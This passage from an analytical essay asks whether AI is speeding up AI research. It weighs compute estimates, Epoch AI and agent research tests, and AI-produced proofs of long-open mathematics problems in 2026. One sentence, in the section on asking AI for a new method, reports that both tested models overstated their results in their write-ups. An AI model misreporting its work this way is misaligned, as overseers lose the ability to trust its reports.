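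The share of effort supplied by AI rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, which shows that AI is doing more of the work that improves AI. That share can't exceed 100 percent, and once it reaches that limit, further acceleration depends on r and on the supply of experiments.

Some of the added effort also costs money. OpenAI reported in July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started very small, but the progress from the extra chips is partly a result of added effort.

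In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute.

This affects estimates of r because researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the part of a model's improvement that training compute doesn't explain. If they overestimated a new model's compute by a factor of three but were right about its predecessor's, they would underestimate the algorithmic gain by a factor of three, and their estimate of r would be too low. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the growth rate or r.

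Kaplan's account makes it unlikely that hardware alone drove recent progress. It doesn't establish that algorithms helped researchers find more algorithms, because Anthropic was also adding staff, running more experiments and using more AI assistance. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that even clever researchers can't easily do without it.

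### Asking AI for a new method

An AI close to running the whole research loop should be able to invent training methods without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested this by asking models to improve on existing training methods and comparing their results with a recent human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Neither had seen the human method, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

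In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in still-unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Agents look much stronger on narrower tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

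These results can be consistent with a doubled pace at Anthropic. A researcher who has working code a day after a good idea, instead of a month after, can test many more ideas. AI then adds a lot of effort, but the supply of good ideas still depends on people and could become the bottleneck as everything else speeds up. In that case, the feedback would weaken over time.

Still, one method and two research questions are a very small sample. The human method was also a successful one picked from a field where most ideas fail, so a typical human researcher with the same budget might have done badly too. The AI systems' failures are good evidence that mid-2026 models couldn't reliably replace AI researchers, but weaker evidence about 2027, since the tested models already have successors.

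### Old problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a separate test of fishing-out, the idea that the easy problems are gone and the rest are extremely hard. This is a natural assumption about problems that good researchers have worked on for decades without success. In 2026, AI systems joined researchers in working on those same problems.

Many of the problems were then solved within a few months. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well efficient algorithms can approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, as Gil Kalai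 reported, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes.

So the slow progress before 2026 was partly due to the limits of the people searching. The estimates of research productivity in crops, chips and medicine are all based on the work of human researchers, so the steep declines they show may be weaker evidence than they seem of what AI researchers could find.

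Even so, a new searcher can increase discoveries without making them compound. If people can fish only the top ten metres of a lake and someone brings a net that reaches twenty, catches jump, then fall again as the second layer empties. In the idea production function, a searcher of this kind raises the constant α and leaves φ unchanged. Showing that φ had risen would require evidence that each solved problem reduced the effort needed for the next.

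About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science, for a total of about 880,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 440 years to work that long. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Some other famous problems, such as P versus NP, remained open in late November.

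Formal proofs are also easier to test than training methods, because a computer can check them without running an experiment. An agent can discard a thousand bad proofs using far less computing power than it would need to train a thousand models. AI's success in mathematics therefore doesn't remove the worry that computing power could limit AI research.

Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

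The gain here seems to have come from searching harder and better with a technique that had been available for twenty years. The technique could still produce good results, and AI found some of them without needing a new method. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. If they do, the record will eventually stop rising however capable the searcher becomes. Even if they don't, the next record may need an idea that neither Elkies nor the AI systems have had.
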